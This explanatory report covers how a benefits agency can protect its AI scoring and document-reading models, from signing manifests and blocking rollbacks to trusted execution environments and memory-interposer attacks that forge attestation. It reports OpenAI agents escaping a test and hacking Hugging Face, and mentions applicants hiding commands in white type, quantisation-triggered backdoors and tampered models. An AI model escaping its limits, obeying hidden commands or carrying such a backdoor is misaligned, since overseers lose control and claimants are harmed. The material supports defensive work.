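*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a similar trick that worked a year later, using a file uploaded as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The file was a TAR archive, an older format that PyTorch still opens but the scanners couldn't read. Loading it connected the victim's computer to a server in Singapore, from which the attacker could type commands. Every scanner on the site either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. The model stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads, though automated tools may account for some of these. A size check would have exposed the file, which was only 10 kilobytes, while a real model with the same architecture would take up hundreds of megabytes.

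Even when a scanner works, people can ignore its warning. In May, Ali found a model that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when loaded (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, and found that none could read any of the malicious samples with unusual packaging. PickleScan also wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (about 25%), and staff who see that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. The team's own scanner, DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do without carrying out the dangerous steps, and considers how the file uses each function. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless files. This is much better, but the same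 team built the scanner and the test set, and attackers have had little time to look for ways around it.

An agency should treat a model file that could not be scanned as having failed the scan. A better policy is to accept only safetensors and similar formats, so that the agency doesn't have to guess what a pickle file will do.

The site that distributes the models can also be attacked. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister. The letter doesn't mention any altered models, but an intruder with enough access could replace both a file and the hash displayed next to it. The agency should therefore rely on the developer's signature instead of the hash.

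### One signature for the whole model

A model usually consists of several files. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The signer lists the files in a manifest, with a hash for each, and signs the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any model format. To check a model, a program verifies the signature on the manifest, then hashes each file again and compares the results with the list. The model passes only if they all match.

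The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends this approach over signing each file separately. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the weights from one version with the threshold from another, and each file would still pass its signature check.

In addition to its scoring model, suppose the housing-benefit agency uses a language model to read the payslips and rental contracts attached to claims. The language model's behaviour depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the software gives it with every document. The agency's manifest could look like this, with invented hashes shortened to eight characters:

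| File | Contents | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash this morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| scoring/weights.safetensors | The four weights | 3f9a…20c1 | 3f9a…20c1 |
| scoring/settings.json | The threshold of 70 | 81d0…b57e | **c46b…0f19** |
| scoring/features.py | Code that computes the features | 5be2…94aa | 5be2…94aa |
| reader/weights.safetensors | The language model's weights | e07c…3d68 | e07c…3d68 |
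| reader/tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into pieces | a913…7f02 | a913…7f02 |
| reader/system_prompt.txt | The standing instructions | 1c5d…e8b4 | 1c5d…e8b4 |

Overnight, somebody raised the threshold to 75. The second row no longer matches, so the software won't start, and Ms Brandt's score of 74 doesn't wrongly send her claim into the queue. If the manifest had covered only the weights, the check would have passed. If it had left out the system prompt, somebody could have deleted the instruction to ignore commands inside a document, and the check would still have passed. That change would help applicants who hide such commands in white type.

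The check should also reject any file that isn't on the list, since an extra Python file could replace part of the feature code. For the same reason, the manifest should include a file that fixes the version of every software library the model uses. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a program that signs and checks models in this format, explains that the program ignores files belonging to the version-control system Git. The agency therefore shouldn't let the model depend on those files.

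Hashing the manifest as well gives a single root hash for the whole model, which the agency can record in the approval document and the inventory. There are six places where somebody could change Ms Brandt's decision. The manifest covers the feature code, the weights and the threshold, but not her tax record, the stored decision or the letter.

### When to sign and when to check

A signature can reveal only tampering that happens after a model is signed. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added malicious code to the company's software while it was being built. SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine key, and thousands of customers installed it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication. Otherwise an insider could alter the model undetected between training and publication.

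The agency's own tests leave a similar gap. If it tests the model on Monday and signs it on Thursday, somebody could replace the file on Wednesday. To prevent this, the agency should hash the files before testing and sign only a manifest with the same hashes.

A signed record can also contain other statements, such as which data the developers used or how well the model scored on a test. SLSA's *Dependency provenance*, a draft from a software supply-chain project, describes a signed record of where a component came from and which checks it passed on arrival. These records show who made a statement but not whether it is true, so a supplier could sign a false test score.

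OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature whenever someone uploads it to a hub, chooses it for an application or uses it as the starting point for another model. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the chip maker NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Maruseac and colleagues also credit contributors at Google, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but contributing to the specification does not mean that these companies sign their own models. The signing program was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025.

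If a supplier doesn't sign its models, the agency can sign them after testing. This protects them from later changes but gives no assurance about what happened before they arrived.

### Where the signing key lives

A thief who has the private key can sign an altered model that every server will accept. If the key is an ordinary file on a server, anyone with administrator rights can copy it. A hardware security module is safer because it creates signatures internally and doesn't release the key. But an intruder who controls the connected server may still be able to request a signature. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping the module offline and requiring two officials to approve each use.

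Sigstore, an open-source project, lets people sign models without keeping a key. The signer logs in with an account from Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but can still sign in someone else's name by taking over their account.

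Sigstore also records each signature in a public transparency log. New entries are added at the end, and anyone who monitors the log can detect attempts to remove or change old ones. The agency's servers can refuse any signature without proof that it was logged, so a thief who signs a model must leave a public trace. If the agency has approved two models this year but the log contains three signatures under its identity, somebody has misused the account.

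The misuse will go unnoticed unless somebody checks the log. Sigstore advises signers to watch for their own identity in the log, and in October 2025 it was still developing a program to automate this. The public log also shows who signed and when, which an agency may not want to disclose. The agency can run a private version of Sigstore instead, but then its own administrators control the log. An outside body should receive copies of the entries so that the administrators can't rewrite them undetected.

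After a signing key is stolen, the agency has to revoke it, which also disables the legitimate models signed with it. If a log or an independent time-stamping service shows which signatures existed before the theft, the servers can continue to accept those. Otherwise, the agency must check and re-sign every model.

### Storage, and what encryption leaves open

A model registry is a database that keeps each version of a model along with its manifest, approval status and history. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommend recording who changed a model and when, and being able to return to a version known to be safe. They also warn that frequent legitimate updates make malicious ones harder to spot.

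A registry helps most if nobody can change an existing version. Developers can add new versions, while the scoring servers can only read them. A storage administrator may still be able to bypass these permissions, so the agency should keep another copy offline or on storage that blocks changes for a fixed period. Regular hash checks will also detect accidental damage, which the NCSC notes can affect a model's performance without causing an error message.

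The NCSC also recommends encrypting stored data. This protects the model if somebody steals a disk, and it hinders bit-flipping attacks such as OneFlip by hiding the weights. Some systems release the decryption key only to hardware that has proved which software it is running.

But encryption doesn't stop an authorised user from changing the model. The operating system decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it and encrypts whatever the program writes back. An administrator can therefore edit a weight as if the disk were unencrypted.

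An attacker without the key can still corrupt the encrypted model. Disk encryption commonly uses XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes and has no check value to detect changes. Changing one bit of an encrypted block makes the whole block decrypt to random-looking data, without any error. If the agency's four weights occupy one such block, all of them would change. The attacker can't choose the new values, but the software would load them unless it also checked the hash.

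### Old versions and last-second swaps

A valid signature shows that the agency once approved a model, but the agency may have withdrawn it since. Suppose version 3 of the scoring model deducted only 5 points for a mismatch, and the agency raised the penalty to 15 in version 4 because too many false claims were getting through. A claim that now scores 65 and goes to an official would have scored 75 under version 3, and the software would have paid it. Somebody who wants such claims to succeed can put version 3 back, and its signature and hashes will still be correct.

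The Update Framework, a widely used design for software updates, prevents this with short-lived signed notices. Every day, the agency's registry signs a notice that lists version 4 as current and expires after 24 hours. The scoring servers refuse any other version and any expired notice. They also store the highest version number they have run and never accept a lower one. The key that signs the daily notices must always be available, which makes it easier to steal, so it should not be the key used to approve models. A thief with only the notice key could choose among approved versions but couldn't introduce a new one.

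If a new model is faulty, the agency can release an earlier model's files again as version 5, with a new signature. Staff need to be careful when they restore servers after a cyberattack, since an old backup may contain an old model.

If the software checks the model file on disk and then reopens it to load the weights, an intruder can swap the file in between. To prevent this, the software should read the file into memory once, hash that copy and use the same copy for inference. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature both after downloading and just before loading.

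The second check is slow for large language models, which tempts operators to skip it. To make it faster, the manifest can contain a separate hash for each part of a large file, so that several processor cores can check the parts at the same time.

To stop an administrator from removing the check, the agency needs to control which program runs, and the stored files alone can't give it that control.

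### Compressed, retrained and retired models

Engineers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run. A common method is quantisation, which rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The compressed file has a completely different hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. The same is true of a model that has been retrained even a little.

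The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that whoever produces a new version of a model should sign it. An engineer who sees compression as a technical detail may leave the compressed model unsigned, then turn off the signature check when it fails. The server would then accept any file, no matter who made it.

The agency also has to test the compressed model again, because rounding can change decisions. If the scoring model's weights were stored as whole numbers, the weight of 0.5 for each month at an address might become 0. Claim B, with 12 months at the address, would then fall from 71 points to 65 and go to an official. Attackers can also exploit rounding. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built language models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously after quantisation, so tests of the original model would not have revealed the malicious behaviour.

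The new manifest should include the root hash of the parent model and describe the compression or retraining. Then, if somebody finds a backdoor in the parent, the agency can trace all the copies made from it.

When the agency replaces a model, it should remove the old version from its servers but keep a signed copy offline, because claimants may appeal months or years later and the agency may have to show how it reached a decision. The archived copy needs protection too, since an old model can help an attacker understand its replacement. The NCSC treats decommissioning as part of limiting what an adversary can learn. The daily notice should already stop servers from loading the retired version, but searching for its hash may turn up forgotten copies on test machines or at suppliers.

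### Which signature algorithms to use

Several findings in late 2026 affect the choice of signature algorithm. Google DeepMind announced in early November that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. RSA is an older algorithm that is secure only if large numbers are hard to split into their prime factors. One weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys at once. US standards already ruled out keys this short for new signatures after 2013, but some old systems and archives still rely on them.

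On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice problems, which are the basis of many newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems much faster than expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that it does not break ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice-based signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

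That week, The Record reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed separate, unpublished findings about cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to newer algorithms, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Without more detail, an agency can't know which of its current algorithms the findings affect.

| Algorithm | Size of a signature | Basis of its security | Position in December 2026 |
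|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 1024-bit key | 128 bytes | Factoring | Unsafe |
| RSA, 3072-bit key | 384 bytes | Factoring | No published break, but a large quantum computer could forge signatures |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | Elliptic curves | No published break, but a large quantum computer could forge signatures |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | Structured lattices | NIST remains confident, but attacks may improve |
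| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | Hash functions | The published lattice and RSA findings don't apply |

SLH-DSA is a good choice for signing stored models. Its signatures are large and slow to produce, which would be a problem for a busy website, but an agency signs only a few models a year, and an 8-kilobyte signature is tiny next to a 100-gigabyte language model. SLH-DSA also depends only on the security of a hash function. The manifest already relies on one, so the agency doesn't have to trust any additional mathematical assumptions.

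The most cautious option is to sign each manifest with both ECDSA and SLH-DSA and have the servers accept a model only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both algorithms. Sigstore's signing program supports only elliptic-curve keys on hardware devices, so the agency would need another program for the SLH-DSA signature.

Old models need new signatures too, starting with those still used for decisions. While the old algorithm is still secure, the agency can verify the existing signature, hash the files again, compare them with the offline copy and sign the manifest with the new algorithms. It doesn't have to retrain or retest the model, because the weights stay the same. Once it has re-signed every model, it should configure its servers to reject the old algorithm. Otherwise, somebody who later breaks that algorithm could forge a signature for an altered model.

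If a model has only a 1024-bit RSA signature, a successful signature check is no longer good evidence that the file is genuine. The agency needs something else to compare the file with, such as an offline backup or a hash in a dated approval document. If it has nothing to compare, it should treat the model as new and scan and test it again before signing it.

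## Protecting the model while it runs

An administrator can replace the program that checks a stored model, or change the weights in memory once the software has loaded them. Ordinary isolation keeps other programs and most intruders away from a running model, but administrators can bypass it. Chip makers developed the trusted execution environment to keep administrators out too. This part of the processor isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine.

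### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The simplest form of isolation is to run the scoring software under its own user account, so that programs under other accounts can't write to its files or memory unless they have administrator rights. A container also gives a program its own view of the disk and network. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so an intruder who finds a flaw in the kernel can break out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, a program that divides up the physical computer. To escape, an intruder usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, and such flaws are rarer than kernel flaws.

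The housing-benefit agency needs these barriers most for the language model that reads attached documents, since the documents come from strangers. A payslip could exploit a flaw in the software that opens PDF files. If that software shares an account with the scoring program, the intruder can then change the threshold. Running the software in its own virtual machine keeps the threshold and the weights out of reach, though the intruder can still falsify the figures it extracts from payslips. Network rules can also limit the scoring server to accepting connections from the case system and making none to the internet, so an outsider with a stolen password can't log in directly.

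An administrator can get around all of this with a debugger, a tool programmers use to inspect and change running programs. They can use it to lower the weight on rent share from 50 to 40 in memory. Ms Brandt would then score 68 instead of 74. The file on disk would still match its signed manifest, and a restart would remove the evidence, as with a flipped bit.

If the agency rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider, the provider's administrators can make the same change without logging in to it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, normally has full read and write access to their memory. Providers restrict their staff with background checks, access audits and separate networks, but the hardware does not enforce these restrictions.

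### From measured start-up to key release

Cloud providers mainly offer two kinds of trusted execution environment for server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program, which leaves less software to trust, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to work with. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX.

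Before the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash, called the launch measurement, of the software in the machine's initial memory. On AMD's chips, a small separate processor does this. The measurement covers only what is in memory at launch, typically the firmware and the kernel, so the agency has to protect the rest of the system with a chain of checks. The kernel checks the scoring software before running it, and the scoring software checks the signed manifest before loading the model. If one check is missing, part of the system can change without changing the measurement. For example, if an image reads its threshold from an unchecked file, its launch measurement is the same whether the file contains 70 or 75.

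While the virtual machine runs, the processor encrypts its memory with a random key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. Encryption alone would not prevent tampering, because the hypervisor controls which physical memory each virtual machine uses. It could swap two encrypted blocks or put back an old one, and the processor would decrypt them as usual. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table recording which virtual machine owns each block of memory and where the block belongs, and the processor checks this table on memory accesses. In TDX, trusted firmware rather than the hypervisor manages the address tables.

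Next, the agency asks for proof of what is running, a step called remote attestation. A verification server on the agency's premises sends the virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine creates a private and a public key, then requests a hardware report containing the random number and a hash of the public key. The hardware adds the launch measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings, and signs the report. Certificates link the signing key to the manufacturer, so the server can confirm that the report came from a genuine Intel or AMD chip.

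The server compares the report with a list of expected values. If all the values match, it sends the key that decrypts the model file, in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The software then loads the model. In tests with TDX, *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) found that a language model with 0.6 billion weights was ready 9 seconds after the key was released, and one with 8 billion weights after 29 seconds.

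Holding back the key prevents altered software from loading the approved model. But an administrator could still start an unprotected program with an altered formula and pass its scores to the payment system. To show where each score came from, the virtual machine can sign it with the private key it created at start-up, and the payment system can reject any score without a valid signature.

### Connecting the processor to a GPU

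The agency's scoring formula runs on an ordinary processor, but its language model may need a graphics card, or GPU, which has its own memory. TDX and SEV-SNP don't protect data on the GPU or on its connection to the main processor. Nvidia has offered protection for this data since the H100, but it works only with a protected virtual machine.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced how the H100 and the virtual machine set up a protected connection. As the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of ordinary memory for the GPU to fetch and decrypt. The GPU also produces an attestation report, signed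 with a key derived from an identity burned into the chip. The agency has to check this report and the virtual machine's, and make sure that both come from the same computer.

The H100's own memory is not encrypted, as Chrapek and colleagues note. The memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues expect that an attacker who tried to open it would probably destroy the chip. The direct links between H100s are also unencrypted, but Nvidia's next generation, which includes the B200, encrypts them.

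Intel and AMD have developed ways for a GPU to use protected memory directly, without the extra copying. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't yet support them on its confidential GPUs.

Nvidia's design is also hard for outsiders to examine because the company keeps much of the software secret. Gu and colleagues had to work out the roles of the GPU's components from patents, public talks and intercepted messages. An agency that relies on the design has little independent evidence that it works as described.

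### Accepting Ms Brandt's score

Suppose the agency rents a server with an AMD processor and runs its scoring software in a protected virtual machine. Before the payment system accepts any scores, the verification server checks the following parts of the attestation report.

| Part of the report | What the agency requires | Tampering this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | They lead to AMD's root certificate, and AMD has not revoked them | A program that only imitates protected hardware |
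| Launch measurement | It matches the hash of the image the agency approved | A system that skips the manifest check |
| Debugging | Off | A host that can read and change the protected memory with debugging commands |
| Firmware versions | They include the fixes for known flaws | A host that exploits an old flaw |
| Random number | The one the agency has just sent | An old report, recorded when the system was still sound |
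| Hash of the public key | It matches the key that will verify the scores | A genuine report presented alongside another machine's scores |
| Chip identity | On the agency's list of accepted machines | A report from a chip in an attacker's own workshop |

Ms Brandt's claim then arrives with her tax record. The virtual machine computes a score of 74, compares it with the threshold and grants the claim. It signs a record containing the claim number, a hash of the inputs, the manifest's root hash, the score and the decision. The payment system verifies the signature and pays her. If somebody at the cloud provider runs a copy with the lower weight on rent share, that copy can compute a score of 68 but can't sign the record with the accepted key.

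The payment system has to carry out this check, so an administrator who can switch the check off can bypass the whole arrangement. The agency should not let the people who run the scoring server control the verification server or the payment system.

One report at each start-up is enough for all the day's scores, but it describes the software at launch. An intruder who exploited a flaw in that software several hours later would control a virtual machine with an accepted report and a valid key. Restarting the machine every night would clear anything that exists only in memory. In the tests in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, restarting took about a minute and a half, so the interruption would be short.

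An accepted report also does not show whether the model is sound. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will correctly measure and report a system that contains a backdoor. The virtual machine would therefore sign scores that include the landlord's hidden bonus. It would also sign scores computed correctly from a falsified tax record.

The cloud provider still controls the power supply, the storage and the network. Its staff can switch the virtual machine off or withhold claims from it. They can also submit a claim twice, once with an old tax record and once with a corrected one, and pass on only the score they prefer. A restarted virtual machine has no reliable record of what it did before, so the agency needs a log that the provider can't rewrite to detect such tampering.

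The client also needs to know that it has connected to the right machine. Programs often combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such a connection from the genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real products, including a Meta system that processes WhatsApp messages. The attested connection confirms which software is running but not which machine it is running on, so a fixed list of accepted chips should make diversion harder, provided that none of the listed machines is compromised.

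### How much speed the protection costs

Recent measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to almost 40%. The differences come more from how the software uses the hardware than from the encryption itself.

Chrapek and colleagues, whose project had Intel's support, tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two other language models on a rented Google Cloud server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used the newer B200. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

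| Hardware | Language model | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel Xeon Gold 6530, TDX | Llama 2 | 5.5% to 10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Xeon Gold 6530s, TDX | Llama 2 | 12% to 24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, AMD host | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4% to 8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, TDX | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
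| Four B200s, TDX, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, TDX, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |

The figures from Wang and colleagues are the drop in total output per second. Their paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% for the same measurements because it divides the difference by the slower speed. Users also waited 22% longer for the first word of an answer with Mistral and 28% longer with Qwen. The test server had Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off, so an agency should not copy its configuration.

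Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown to communication. Sending a task from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. A language model may need well over a hundred such tasks for each step of its output. In an artificial test with 181 tasks per step, the calculations on the GPU took no longer with protection, but when the tasks were sent one by one, each step took 2.4 times as long as without it. When the software combined all the tasks into a single command, the slowdown was only 4%.

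The housing-benefit agency could manage even the larger slowdowns. The scoring formula takes far less than a second with or without protection. Suppose the language model needs 30 seconds to read the documents for one claim. Without protection, 800 claims would take one GPU 6 hours and 40 minutes. A 17.5% drop in speed would extend this to about 8 hours and 5 minutes, and a 39% drop to about 11 hours, so the work would still be finished within the day.

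The agency might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that for small batches of short texts, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per word as a protected Intel processor. The GPU became better value with larger batches and longer texts. Both are much cheaper than homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption can be 10,000 times slower and doesn't show whether somebody has changed the result.

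Many agencies score claims with decision trees, which are much smaller than language models. *MammothDP* (2026) trained such trees in a trusted execution environment and found that the environment added 0.02 to 5 seconds. Most of the extra time came from rewriting the program so that its running time would not reveal anything about the data. An agency that cares only about integrity may be able to skip this protection for the scoring code, but it still needs it for the code that handles the signing key, because anyone who learned the key could forge scores.

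Trusted execution environments are already in use in the public sector. The specifications of gematik, Germany's national agency for digital health, require operators of the electronic patient record to process records in one, so that the operators' staff can't read them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, worked with the Estonian company Cybernetica on a prototype for analysing mobile-phone location data. Neither system decides claims, and both projects mainly concerned confidentiality, so they provide little evidence of how well the technology would protect automated government decisions.

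### Attacks through the memory slots

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated these environments with interposers, which are small, cheap circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. They can record or interfere with the data that passes through them.

The attacks exploit compromises that chip makers made to protect large amounts of memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that identical data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted data. Someone watching the connection can therefore learn to recognise particular values without breaking the encryption. The processor also cannot tell whether encrypted data is current, so it accepts an old value that somebody has put back. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Server versions support up to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail*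 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues.

Two attacks from autumn 2025 worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively recorded encrypted data and matched it to known values. Intel (2025) acknowledged that this could expose the keys that sign SGX attestation reports. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses, which let an attacker alter protected memory or replay old data, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The interposers used in the attacks cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

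TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel server's attestation key by recording its memory traffic while it signed a report. The server was up to date, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. With the key, they could sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer. They also ran a GPU program without any protection and passed the checks by presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation report as their own. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, though the attacker also has to control the server's operating system.

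TEE.fail only recorded data. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* (2026) that an interposer could interfere with DDR5 as well. Their device makes the memory module discard a write and suppresses the error signal, so the old data stays in place and the processor doesn't detect the failure. On a TDX server, they used this to take control of the tables that assign memory to virtual machines. They could then switch another virtual machine into debugging mode, copy its memory and restore its original settings. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier ones had only read data.

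They also forged the launch measurement, which matters more for government decisions. An attacker could start a virtual machine with the rent weight lowered to 40 and overwrite its launch measurement with that of the approved image. The hardware would then sign a report that passed every check in the agency's table, including the one on chip identity, because the chip is genuine and accepted. The agency would release the model key and accept the score of 68. TDX has an optional stricter mode that prevents the attack on other people's virtual machines, but not this forgery.

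| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | The server's DDR4 memory slots | Up to about $1,000 | Read data protected by SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | The server's DDR4 memory slots | Under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX, and also broke SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | The server's DDR5 memory slots, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Stole an Intel attestation key and forged SGX and TDX reports |
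| DDRop, 2026 | The server's DDR5 memory slots for a few minutes, and control of its host software | $159 in parts | Changed protected memory and forged TDX launch measurements |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware | A device such as a graphics card | Changed memory protected by SEV-SNP and forged attestation reports |

### Attacks without an interposer

Mior, which a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, interferes with an AMD server's start-up and doesn't involve the memory slots. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how it works. During start-up, the chip's security processor fills in the table that records who owns each block of memory. The team changed the server's settings so that these entries went to a graphics card the team controlled. The card could return the right values when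 the security processor read them back, so the start-up finished without errors. But part of the real table stayed empty, and the hypervisor could then rewrite the protections.

The team used this to turn on debugging in a protected virtual machine, then read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports with the measurement of a harmless one. The researchers ran Mior on one processor from AMD's latest generation and think that the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. Their own page, *Mior* (2026), classes the attack as software-only.

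A second attack in the same month, Skyfall, reads data but doesn't change it. *SKYFALL* describes how a hypervisor can recover parts of a protected virtual machine's state from traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. In one test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. An attacker who stole a signing key in a similar way could forge scores, so such a leak can also threaten integrity.

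*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, so an attacker can sign false reports that the firmware is up to date. Installing an update afterwards can't make the secret safe again. An agency should remove any Milan server from its list of accepted machines.

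### Whether the chip makers' answer is good enough

Intel and AMD responded to the interposer attacks by saying that their products don't protect against them. Intel wrote that its memory encryption doesn't protect integrity against someone with physical access, and that it didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities. It kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the attack on DDR5. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

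This answer is reasonable for a ministry that runs its own data centre and guards it well. A trusted execution environment is a serious obstacle to an outsider who gains administrator rights over the internet, or to an administrator working in another city, because neither can install an interposer remotely. Someone with both administrator rights and a key to the server room is dangerous, because most of the attacks need both. The ministry can give these to different people, require two people for every visit and lock the server cases. It also has to inspect new and repaired machines, since De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that somebody could install an interposer during delivery.

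Good physical security does less to reassure people outside the ministry. Suppose a court suspects that the ministry's leadership altered the model and asks for the attestation reports. The leadership controls the servers and the building, so it could have ordered staff to forge them. The reports are useful evidence of whether a lone administrator tampered with the model, but the court would need an independent inspection of the hardware before relying on them to decide whether the ministry itself did.

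For a rented cloud, the chip makers' answer conflicts with the main reason for using it. Providers advertise the technology as a way for customers to protect their data even from the provider. Asad and colleagues observe that the provider usually runs the hypervisor and also owns the building. AMD's design guards against the provider as operator of the software, but relies on it to keep people away from the memory slots. This protects the agency from a hacker who takes over the provider's hypervisor and from most of the provider's staff, but not from the provider as an organisation or from a government that can order it to open a server.

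Large providers guard their buildings, and *TEE Anchor* argues that this makes their machines more resistant to interposers. A small hosting company may not offer the same protection. The agency's contract should specify who may enter the server room and how the provider inspects its memory modules.

The agency also has to know that a report comes from a guarded building. An attacker could buy a server with the same processor, extract its attestation key at home and use it to vouch for any software. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a server's location or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. TEE Anchor proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, and Intel suggests that owners use their platform certificates to show which machines they control. These measures would stop an attacker using a server at home, but they can't detect an interposer in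 an approved machine.

Mior points out that AMD's own threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted, so the flaw is within what AMD set out to protect against. The Hacker News reports that AMD is fixing it. AMD lists new firmware for its security processor, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send a further update in December to server makers, who then have to pass it on to their customers. An agency that doesn't trust the operator of an affected AMD server should treat the server's reports as weak evidence until it has installed the updates. It should then raise the minimum firmware version in its own checks, because otherwise the operator could reinstall the old version.

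An agency with a small model can also avoid depending on one chip maker. It could score every claim twice, on an Intel server in its own building and on an AMD server at a cloud provider, and send the claim to an official if the scores differ. An attacker would then have to defeat two different designs in two places. Scoring twice takes little computing for a formula with four weights. Comparing the results is harder with a language model, because small rounding differences between processors can change the wording of its output.

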